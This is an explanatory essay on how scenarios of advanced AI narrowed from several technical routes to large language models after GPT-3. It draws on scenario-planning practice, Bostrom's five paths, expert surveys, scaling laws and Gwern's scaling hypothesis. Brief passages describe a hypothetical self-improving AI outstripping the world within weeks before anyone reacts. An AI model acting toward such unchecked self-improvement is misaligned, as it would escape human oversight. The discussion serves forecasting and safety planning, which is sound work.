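# Why scenarios of advanced AI narrowed to language models after 2020

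## Scenario sets and the routes to advanced AI

A scenario of advanced AI is a written account of how machines might come to match people at most intellectual work, and of what could follow for economies, governments and human safety. Researchers, think tanks and AI companies write them to work out what to prepare for. Until about 2020, scenarios covered several technical routes to advanced AI, from software copies of human brains to programs that reason with explicit rules. Most scenarios since then start from the large language model, a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention to this kind of system in 2020. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far outstrip people, is an example of the newer type.

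Did the other routes to advanced AI really disappear, and if so, was there a good reason? Answering these questions requires some terms, the oldest of which come from corporate planning.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Forecasters estimate a number about the future, such as a date, a quantity or a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had said 2060.

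*What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide that the consultancy Global Business Network produced for nonprofits, describes scenarios as stories about how the future might unfold and stresses that they are not predictions. Planners write them in sets, usually of three or four. A set is successful if the people who used it learned something and acted on it, even if none of the stories came true.

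The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s under its planner Pierre Wack. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so their forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them. One of his examples is the American recession of 1982. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth for the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

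Sarma and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and the RAND team recommends that governments treat advanced AI the same way, by choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with. By that standard, a technical approach can deserve its own scenario even if nobody thinks it is the most likely route to advanced AI.

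### How an uncertainty drops out of the set

Scearce and Fulton describe the usual procedure for writing scenarios. Planners list the outside forces that could affect their decision. They regard some of these as more or less settled, such as the ageing of a population, and call them "predetermined elements". The rest are uncertainties. Planners keep the two or three that are both most important and most uncertain, draw each as an axis between two extremes, cross two of the axes, and write one story for each of the four quadrants.

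Suppose a ministry wants to prepare for advanced AI, and decides that what matters most is the pace of progress and the number of developers at the front. It gets four futures:

| | One developer far ahead | Several developers level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | One company sells steadily better AI for twenty years, and regulators come to treat it like a utility | Rivals compete on price, and schools, courts and employers have time to adapt |
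| Sudden progress | One company's systems outstrip all others within months, before the ministry can react | Several companies race, and each cuts safety work to keep up |

The four stories differ a good deal, so a policy that does tolerably in all of them, such as a public body that inspects very large training runs, will look robust. But all four have the same kind of machine, because the ministry never drew an axis for how developers built it. If the first human-level machine turned out to be a copy of a scanned brain, the inspectors would be watching the wrong laboratories, and the scenarios would not have prepared them for this.

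Six uncertainties with two outcomes each combine into 64 futures, but a two-axis matrix shows only four. The other four uncertainties stay fixed at whatever values the scenario writers assumed, perhaps without noticing.

Shell's planners also built a shared assumption into a set of scenarios. Their set from around 1971 had a business-as-usual story, one in which oil-producing governments tripled their tax, one with low growth, and one with a turn to coal and nuclear power. According to Wack, the planners assumed in all four that the producers would increase their take when an agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975, but the oil crisis came in 1973. The planners went on to study what each producing country wanted, and Wack credits them with preparing managers for the crisis, though not for its timing.

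Wack also objected to crossing two obvious uncertainties. An early trial at Shell's French company combined the supply of natural gas with the future of French oil regulation, and produced only four futures with simplistic and conflicting strategies. The useful work began when his team studied the uncertainties closely enough to learn which were already settled. Many planners seem to have missed this lesson. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of methods, counts more than two dozen techniques and reports that most practitioners know only the matrix.

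Sarma and colleagues report that AI scenarios typically differ in the speed of "takeoff", the move from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. They also mention a scheme that sorts futures by takeoff speed, how centralised ownership is and the role of governance. None of the dimensions they name concerns the method used to build advanced AI.

### The official future

Some assumptions are so common in an organisation that nobody thinks to draw an axis for them. Peter Schwartz, whose 1991 book popularised the matrix, and his colleagues at Global Business Network call these assumptions together the "official future". Scearce and Fulton define it as the set of commonly held beliefs about the outside world that an organisation implicitly expects to come true. To uncover it, they suggest that a planner interview insiders, work out what the existing strategy takes for granted, write this down and show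 it to outsiders. The planner can then ask how the official future might be wrong and write at least two stories that depart from it.

Wack included a similar scenario, which he called "surprise-free", in his sets. In his experience it rarely came to pass, but he kept it because managers who did not find their own outlook in the set were likely to reject the whole exercise.

In these terms, the dispute about AI comes down roughly to why writers expect language models to lead to advanced AI first. If they have good grounds, that route is a predetermined element, and planners are right to leave it off the axes. If they expect it mainly because everyone around them does, it is an official future. The finished scenarios would look identical in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing the writers' reasons.

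With little effort, planners can also rehearse an unexpected event, which they call a "wild card", without building their strategy around it. Scearce and Fulton give the example of a teaching hospital in Oregon that thought through an eruption of Mount Hood, a volcano quiet since the nineteenth century. Somebody who thinks brain copying is unlikely could treat it the same way.

### Six routes

A route, in what follows, is a technical way by which advanced AI might first be reached. Six of them recur in the literature.

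The language-model route begins with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well, then repeats the process with a bigger network, more text and more computation. The developer then trains the resulting network further for particular tasks.

Reinforcement learners trained from scratch learn by trial and error, without text. An agent tries actions in a game or simulated world and gradually does more of what earns a reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and Go this way, by playing against itself. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed a related but more ambitious approach. Researchers would write an outer program that searches for good learning systems, much as evolution produced brains, instead of following what he called the manual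 path, on which people invent the parts of an intelligent machine and then assemble them.

Brain-inspired learners use principles from neuroscience and psychology without copying any individual brain. Clune called reverse-engineering the brain the "mimic path" and named Henry Markram's Blue Brain project as its most famous example. Other proposals borrow less from biology. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a paper on charting paths to human-level AI, discusses one based on compositionality (making new ideas out of familiar parts), understanding cause and effect, and learning how to learn.

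Hybrid systems combine two traditions that competed for decades. Symbolic researchers write down facts and rules for a program to reason with, while connectionist researchers let a network learn from examples. *A Survey of Brain Inspired Technologies for Engineering* (2016) covers both traditions and the advantages of combining them.

Whole brain emulation, the brain-copying idea from the ministry's example, means scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer.

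Enhanced human cognition differs from the other routes because it concerns people. Drugs, genetic selection or implants might produce humans of unusual ability, who might then build advanced AI or make it less necessary. This route is on the list because earlier writers often asked how any intelligence well above today's human level could arise, whether biological or not.

Experts used to see many possible routes to advanced AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts on which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. They could choose as many as they liked from a list that did not include language models. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, large-scale datasets 35.5%, methods that were still completely unknown 32.5%, whole brain emulation 29.0% and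 logic-based systems 21.3%.

### The test for a language-model route

Scenarios have become harder to sort under one of these headings, because the leading systems of late 2026 combine several routes. Their developers still begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a vast body of text and computer code, and often images and sound. They then train it towards the answers that human raters prefer. Next they use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Finally, they connect the network to tools so that it can search the web, run code and work through long jobs on a computer.

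"Language model" is a poor label for all of that. Reinforcement learning is central to a rival route, and a network that sends its proofs to a rule-based checker is a hybrid by any older definition. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of work across neuroscience and AI, similarly describes the old division between symbols and networks as blurred. Outsiders also cannot tell how much each stage contributes to a system's ability, because companies keep much of their training method private. So someone who said in 2020 that language models would never be enough and someone who said they would be can both believe the same product proves them right.

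One can classify most scenarios by asking whether their explanation of how AI becomes advanced would still be coherent without text pretraining.

A scenario in which today's kind of agent improves through ever more reinforcement learning follows the language-model route, however little of the computing budget goes to text. Without pretraining on text, the agent would know no language or code, and the later training would have nothing to build on. A language model paired with a proof checker depends on that pretraining in the same way. An AlphaZero-like agent trained in simulated worlds does not, and neither does a network that learns from video and a robot body. An emulated brain doesn't depend on it either, unless the scenario has language models do the neuroscience that makes the emulation possible. In that case the language models are the advanced AI, and the emulation comes afterwards.

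The test gives no clear result for scenarios in which "AI" gets better and the author never explains how. In those cases, it helps to check where the dates and abilities come from. If the imagined system writes software brilliantly years before it can tidy a kitchen, and the author set the dates by extending a trend measured on language models, then the scenario still assumes text pretraining without stating it.

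### Two narrowings

The claim that alternatives to language models disappeared from AI scenarios after 2020 usually combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that writers narrowed from many routes to scaled deep learning, meaning large neural networks of any sort that improve as their builders add computation and data. The second is that they narrowed further, to networks pretrained on text. A scenario built around a huge network that learns in simulated worlds supports the first claim and counts against the second.

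The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is decent evidence of the narrowing to deep learning. It states that contemporary forecasting focuses on deep learning, and it covers whole brain emulation in an appendix, under alternative pathways. (Language models wrote most of the first draft and people checked it, so the report is probably a better guide to the literature than to what its four authors would have said unprompted.) Its evidence of a narrowing to language models is less direct. The report treats whether scaling existing deep learning architectures will be sufficient as the field's central question, and that wording would also cover networks not trained on language. Yet the optimists it describes expect to add tool use, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, a combination that describes a language model with added capabilities. Forecasters evidently still disagree about routes,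 since the doubters include Yann LeCun, who has proposed a different architecture and holds that current systems lack a model of the world.

Whether a route "vanished" therefore needs checking case by case, because an author can leave it out, mention it, or build a future around it. Only the last puts the route into a scenario set. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts about computers with subjective experience, mentions brain emulations in the argument that they would come first only if machine learning stalls. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists new algorithms and learning paradigms as one of four pathways, and allows for progress on all four at once. But those pathways lead from human-level AI to something far above it, so they don't cover who reaches human-level AI first or how.

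Expectations before 2020 may have been less varied than a list of six routes suggests. Müller and Bostrom's survey reports 29% for whole brain emulation overall, but 46% among respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence and zero among those from the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Clune, writing a year before GPT-3, brought up the mimic path only late in his essay and still considered the other two paths the main ones. Some of the narrowing may just be scenario writers adopting what leading AI researchers already thought, and dropping routes that never had much support among the people building the machines.

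## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the routes considered before GPT-3

The best-known list of routes to superintelligence from before GPT-3 is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and ran the expert survey with Vincent Müller. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field. The book's second chapter covers five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom thought artificial intelligence would probably be the first to succeed.

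### Five paths to superintelligence

AI was also the path Bostrom found hardest to describe precisely. Nobody knew how to build a generally intelligent program, and he could name only some features it would probably need, such as the ability to learn, handle uncertain information and form concepts from raw experience.

One argument that such a program is possible is that natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who do aim at it should manage it faster. Bostrom was wary of this argument because engineers have matched evolution at flight but remain far behind it at self-repair and immune defence. He also estimated the computing power needed to simulate evolution. He put the world's insects at about 10²⁴ neurons, raised the figure to 10²⁵ to cover other animals, and allowed a billion years for nervous systems to evolve. A very simple model of a neuron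 needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, so simulating the billion years in one year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Bostrom's full range was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, while the fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10¹⁶. He thought that another century of hardware growth at the usual pace would not close the gap.

A programmer could search far more efficiently than nature did, but Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computing needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, so the estimate gives almost no guidance on dates. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online group that worked through the book in 2014 and 2015, guessed that $500 billion would buy too little computing by ten to twenty orders of magnitude, but gave more than a 1% chance that a good theory of evolution would make the project feasible immediately.

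Programmers can also start from the brain, borrowing its general principles without copying it in detail. Bostrom gave neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples of techniques already borrowed this way. His account of the paths therefore includes the precursors of today's language models, but he did not discuss making them enormous and training them on text. He mentioned language software earlier in the book, among the successes of narrow AI, and remarked that the programmers of the newer translation systems, which learned from texts in two languages, did not need to speak either one.

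He also described a "seed AI", a modest program good enough at programming to improve its own design, with each improved version then improving itself again. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon have the right insight and write one on an ordinary personal computer.

Developers of a whole brain emulation would not have to understand thought, but they would need good enough microscopes, software that turns the images into a model, and a computer that can run it. Bostrom thought this would eventually work, and that emulated animals would probably give some warning before the first emulated person. But biologists had mapped the connections of a worm with 302 neurons by the mid-1980s and nobody had yet emulated it, so he ruled out this path for the next fifteen years or so. He also expected emulation research to contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, meaning programs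 that use the brain's principles without reproducing a particular brain, so he thought AI would probably arrive first even if emulation research went quickly.

Bostrom was confident that biological enhancement could work. Doctors can already screen IVF embryos for some diseases, and with better genetic data they could select for intelligence too. He estimated that picking the best of two embryos would gain about 4 IQ points, the best of ten 11.5 and the best of a hundred 18.8. Selection over several generations would gain much more. If scientists learned to turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could produce ten or more generations in a few years, and he thought the resulting people might on average equal the cleverest person in history. But the children would still take twenty years to grow up. After adding time for research and for parents to accept the idea, he expected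 little effect on society before the middle of the century.

Bostrom thought brain implants were a much less promising route, because surgery carries risks such as infection and mental decline, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits by looking at a screen. The human eye already takes in nearly 10 million bits a second, so the limit is how fast the brain can make sense of information. Speeding that up would require replacing most of the brain with a machine, and anyone able to do that could leave the machine outside the skull.

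The last path is better organisation. Companies, scientific communities and whole societies can solve problems that no member could solve alone, and Bostrom listed prediction markets, lie detectors and a smarter internet among the things that might help them. He thought better organisation might produce a weak kind of superintelligence in the long run, but would more likely help people make progress on the other paths.

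Three of Bostrom's five paths improve people or groups of people, and the other two involve building a new mind. Four of the six routes described earlier (language models, reinforcement learners, brain-inspired learners and hybrids) fall within the one path he calls artificial intelligence. His chapter covers a wide range of kinds of mind but a much narrower range of ways to build AI.

Bostrom divided AI more finely in an article for The Conversation in September 2014, distinguishing brain-inspired AI, a mathematical approach from first principles, and brute force, by which he meant mainly programs that evolve on huge amounts of hardware. Language models fit none of these neatly, but brute force comes closest, because he thought massive hardware could partly make up for a lack of mathematical insight. He considered that a drawback, since people might get such a machine working without understanding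 it.

### What the list was for

Bostrom listed several paths mainly to argue that superintelligence could still arrive if one of them failed. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the paths are, and a commenter on *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the reading group, objected that they are few and not independent. The commenter thought organisations and enhanced people would soon hit limits, and that only digital minds had a realistic chance of going far beyond today's intelligence. The objection seems about half right. Emulation and AI both need powerful computers, and emulation shares its neuroscience with brain-inspired AI. Embryo selection needs neither, so it could still work if both of them failed, but it would only reach the weak form of superintelligence.

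Bostrom also cared about the order in which the technologies arrived, because a government or a funder can choose to speed up one and not another. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, lists three supposed advantages of getting emulations before AI: people would understand how emulations perform, emulations would have human values, and the takeoff might be slower. Bostrom doubted all three. Nobody would know how a modified emulation might behave, a copy good enough to do useful work might not keep the original person's values, and human values are not always reassuring. An emulation project might also accidentally produce neuromorphic AI, which he probably feared more than either emulations or other kinds of AI. And AI would still arrive later, so people would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

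Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that he would prefer to enhance human cognition first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. He accepted that this would probably make machine intelligence arrive sooner.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2017), then an applied physicist at Yale, compared three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Programmers might build it from scratch, base it loosely on the brain, or emulate a particular person. Eth argued for developing emulations first. He thought that designs would become less safe as they drew more on the brain, because it would be harder to give them chosen values. He considered full emulation much safer than designs only loosely based on the brain, because a copied person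 would have compassion and other human values.

Eth responded to the problem of two transitions by arguing that emulations would be good at handling the second. They could think much faster than ordinary people, and people would probably choose to upload somebody intelligent and decent. If a team of such emulations could not build AI safely, he argued, ordinary humans would have even less chance. But he noted that emulations might instead be selected by the market, as in a world imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, where firms copy whichever ones are most profitable. Competition might then lead firms to skip safeguards.

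*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* therefore recommended developing nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that would record activity inside a living brain. Eth thought emulation would need them and brain-inspired AI might not, so better probes would favour the safer route. Planners who consider only one route have no reason to discuss such an option. But the recommendation is weak evidence that many people were thinking about several routes, because Eth described the paper as largely building on Bostrom's work.

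### What the experts ticked

Müller and Bostrom surveyed a broader sample of opinion in late 2012 and the first half of 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that they invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 replies.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
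|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Some sceptics stayed away on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. They found no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, though three answers are too few to settle much.

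The first question, on research approaches, had 17 possible answers, none of them related to language. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, followed closely by cognitive architectures (programs that integrate several mental abilities) and algorithms from computational neuroscience, at 42.0% each. Neural networks came next, then faster hardware at 37.3%, then large-scale datasets.

The fourth, fifth and sixth most popular answers were neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which are the main ingredients of the language-model route. Anyone who chose all three came fairly close to describing how OpenAI would build GPT-3, but the published totals do not show how many people did.

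The question is a poor guide to which route the experts expected. It asked what might contribute the most, so a respondent who ticked cognitive science may have seen it as an aid to neural networks. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and they described the options as an eclectic mix of no great significance. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out, the options covered only artificial intelligence and emulation, so the survey gives no evidence either way about embryo selection, implants or better organisations.

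The groups clearly differed only on emulation. About 33 of the AGI attendees (46%) chose it, out of about 49 respondents in total, so roughly two thirds of its support came from a single group. Müller and Bostrom describe that group's members as committed to making general intelligence the aim of AI research again. About 16% of the other respondents chose emulation. None of the most-cited authors did, but only 29 of them replied. Even if one in ten of them favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would contain no supporters about one time in twenty.

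### Arguments about speed and structure

Other well-known disagreements before 2020 were only partly about routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2000s that a self-improving AI might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. One small project could then overtake the rest of the world before anybody reacted. Yudkowsky's scenario, which the researcher Steven Byrnes has since revived, does not specify a technique, but it is most plausible if general intelligence depends on a few deep insights that a small team could find. If general intelligence instead depends on very large amounts of computing, rivals can see the project coming and fund their own.

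In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, instead described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. One of those tasks is developing new services. Together, the services would have general ability, and no single system would need to rewrite itself. Drexler deliberately said little about the route, since he advised people to look at what AI systems do for their users rather than how developers implement them.

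A ministry would have to stop a single project in time in Yudkowsky's future, but supervise thousands of products in Drexler's. Either future could come from several techniques, so writers could argue about takeoff and the number of systems without discussing how anyone would build them. According to Sarma and colleagues, takeoff and the number of systems are also among the dimensions on which AI scenarios usually differ today.

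### Narrowing before 2020

Meanwhile deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was pulling ahead of other techniques. In the autumn of 2012, at about the time Müller and Bostrom were starting their survey, a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers soon had similar success with speech and translation. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its networks had learned from records of human games and then from playing against themselves, and a search program used them to choose moves. AlphaGo was good evidence for deep learning, and arguably for reinforcement learning and hybrid systems too, but it did not involve text.

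Safety researchers were also turning towards systems that learn. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed that they plan for "prosaic" AGI, which people would build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He claimed only that this was conceivable. If it happened, developers would not know how to give the machine the right aims and might not learn how while building it, so he thought somebody should study the case in advance. Researchers can also study existing methods now, whereas they can do very little about a technique that nobody has invented.

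Christiano's reasoning supports concentrating on one route even if it is not the most likely, because it concerns where research would be useful. A scenario writer who adopts his conclusion therefore needs a further argument about how likely the route is. A newcomer who sees most safety researchers working on present-day methods could easily assume that they all expect those methods to succeed.

By 2016, even Yudkowsky's institute was writing about learning systems, though some of its researchers doubted that mainstream AI would teach anyone much about the deeper puzzles of intelligence. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas, all concerned with keeping such systems in line with their operators' interests as they become more intelligent and autonomous.

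Eth wrote in 2017 that most research on aligning AGI with human values assumed that people would program it from scratch, and that researchers often treated it either as an extension of existing machine learning or as an abstract ideal agent. He added that they had done comparatively little work on the risks and benefits of the other paths. So safety researchers were well into the first of the two narrowings, from many routes to deep learning, three years before GPT-3.

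### Evidence or the lack of it

Some of the earlier variety came from ignorance. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that nobody knew which path would succeed first, and about a third of the survey's respondents selected methods that nobody had yet discovered. People with no idea how to build a thinking machine have little reason to rule out any method, so one would expect the list of candidates to shrink once a method started to work.

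Bostrom had earlier built a forecast around a single route. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's processing power, asked when computers would match it, and looked to software that learns from the bottom up, as brains do. This reliance on hardware and learning looks closer to what developers later did than most of the 2014 chapter does. By 2014 he was considering more routes and was more open to late dates, and it was only afterward that other writers narrowed the routes they considered.

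Bostrom had positive evidence for some of the paths other than AI. He based his estimates for embryo selection on measured heritability, and emulation needs better equipment more than a new idea. But he expected genetic enhancement to matter only from about 2050, and he cited a technical roadmap that put the equipment for emulation at around mid-century, with wide uncertainty. Either path could come first only if AI progress was slow. Once AlexNet and AlphaGo made AI look faster, a writer had good grounds to drop both as first routes, even though nothing had gone wrong in genetics or neuroscience. Both would still have been useful in a scenario where AI research stalls.

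This argument does not rule out the other ways of building AI. An agent that learns in simulated worlds, a network that borrows more from the brain, or a hybrid of networks and explicit rules could arrive just as soon, because it can use the same chips as a language model and many of the same training methods. To drop those routes, writers needed evidence that pretraining on text in particular would lead to general ability. Before 2020 they had only hints of that, from smaller language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2.

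## GPT-3 and Gwern's essay on the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI published much stronger evidence in May 2020 with a new model, GPT-3. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) instead of 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for, and its text predictions had improved along a curve that OpenAI researchers had published four months earlier.

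### What GPT-3 could do

At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-3's parameters fixed. They gave it a prompt containing solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text. If the prompt lists English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence, for instance, a model that predicts well should continue with the translation. They called this "in-context learning", and also tested GPT-3 with a single example and with only an instruction.

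GPT-3 was tested on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage using the context of the whole passage. The best earlier model scored 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. Other researchers had concluded that much bigger models and datasets were not the way forward, because doubling the size of an earlier model had improved LAMBADA results by only 1.5%. GPT-3 was ten times the size of that doubled model, and its gains were far larger.

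On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned system scored 68.0%, even though it could look up documents and GPT-3 relied on what it had learned in training.

But GPT-3 did badly on other tests. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it scored 29.9%, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6%. It also struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) names two more benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, on which purpose-trained models stayed ahead. A bug in OpenAI's filtering also left some test questions in the training text, including a significant minority of LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues found that this probably made little difference to the LAMBADA score.

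GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that OpenAI trained on the same amount of text, and the smallest had 125 million parameters. The average score across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

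### The scaling laws

They had a reason to expect this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had trained language models of many sizes and measured how their "loss" changed with size. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

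Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are plentiful:

| Quantity in short supply | Loss | Effect of having ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 20% |
| Computation, C, in petaflop-days | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss falls by 11% |

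A petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The last row works out as 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, so using ten times the computation would reduce a model's loss from 2.00 to about 1.78. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. These returns are poor but predictable, so a developer could estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it.

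GPT-3 was a good test of the formula. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so OpenAI used about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,650 petaflop-days, to train 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.76, and the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to their own models gives 1.73. They reported that the power law had continued for two more orders of magnitude with little or no departure.

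The word "law" overstates how general this relationship is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes such formulas as local fits to data, with slopes that differ from one setting to another. It also adds a floor, L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. Some such floor must exist, since nobody can predict every word that a stranger will write. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but they expected the curve to flatten eventually.

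Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a lower loss shows that a model predicts better overall but not what it has improved at. The improvement might come from better reasoning or from remembering more football results. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better scores on a wide range of tasks, but no one could have predicted from the formulas alone that GPT-3 would do well on TriviaQA and poorly on Natural Questions.

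Researchers have since revised the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most extra computation for a bigger model, so ten times the computation meant about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the size of models such as GPT-3 to this advice. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each in this example. They recommended training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the revised formula, with separate terms for model size and amount of text, and a 2023 extension for text repeated in training.

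Developers could therefore have trained a better model for what GPT-3 cost, which was good news for anyone relying on scale. The revision also meant that developers would run short of text sooner than Kaplan's formulas implied.

### Gwern's argument

The best-known interpretation of these results is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, wrote in the months after GPT-3 appeared. He had expected the gains from size to be running out by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was larger than that and the gains had not slowed.

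Gwern began with what he called the "blessings of scale". He argued that large problems are often easier than small ones for neural networks, the reverse of most research, and that faults researchers had tried to fix with clever designs would go away if the network, the data and the problem were all made bigger. Most of his examples did not involve language. Game-playing agents that trained on a few hundred levels of a video game learned only those levels, but agents that trained on thousands could cope with new ones. OpenAI had trained the controller for a robot hand in millions of randomly altered simulations, and it learned to test how the hand was behaving and adjust.

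Gwern guessed that a large network contains many partial solutions at once, and that the ones that memorise answers develop first because they are simple. But the internet contains far too many sums for a network to memorise them all, and with enough text a general procedure for addition takes up less room than a list of answers and predicts better.

Gwern thought the same pressure produced learning to learn, or "meta-learning". When training text contains a huge variety of tasks, each appearing only briefly, a network predicts better if it can work out the current task from the surrounding words. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to do this, and GPT-2 mostly could not. Gwern considered this ability much more important than any benchmark score.

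Gwern then explained why predicting text should lead to general intelligence. A network first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, which words go together and how grammar works. After that, it can only improve by getting the content right, and these late improvements barely change the loss. One of his examples was a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing between "he" and "she" at random, instead of always choosing correctly, would raise a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun at once. So the last small reductions in loss may require the most understanding, and he argued that a model which predicted text as well as people do could hardly lack anything important.

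Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3. It shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but getting close to one might take more text than exists, or an impossibly large network. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had gained new abilities for only a few million dollars.

Gwern distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. The strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a design they can enlarge uniformly, more sophisticated behaviour will follow from simply training bigger networks. The weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of what a mammal's brain does, although they can then enlarge each part. The weak hypothesis is close to the brain-inspired route. Forecasters who accept the strong hypothesis can try to date advanced AI by projecting how much computation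 developers will buy, as later timeline models did. Those who accept the weak one also have to guess when the algorithms will be invented.

Neither hypothesis is specifically about text. Gwern called GPT-3's training data impoverished, and he expected a far larger network to follow, which would learn from video, photographs, documents and robots, and serve as the core of an agent that plans and learns by trial and error on thousands of tasks. His essay is therefore a direct argument for narrowing scenarios to scaled deep learning, but a much less direct one for narrowing them further to language models. He did give one reason to favour text. Game-playing agents and robots had lacked an efficient way to learn about the world in general, and he thought developers could fill this gap by building a model like GPT-3 into such systems.

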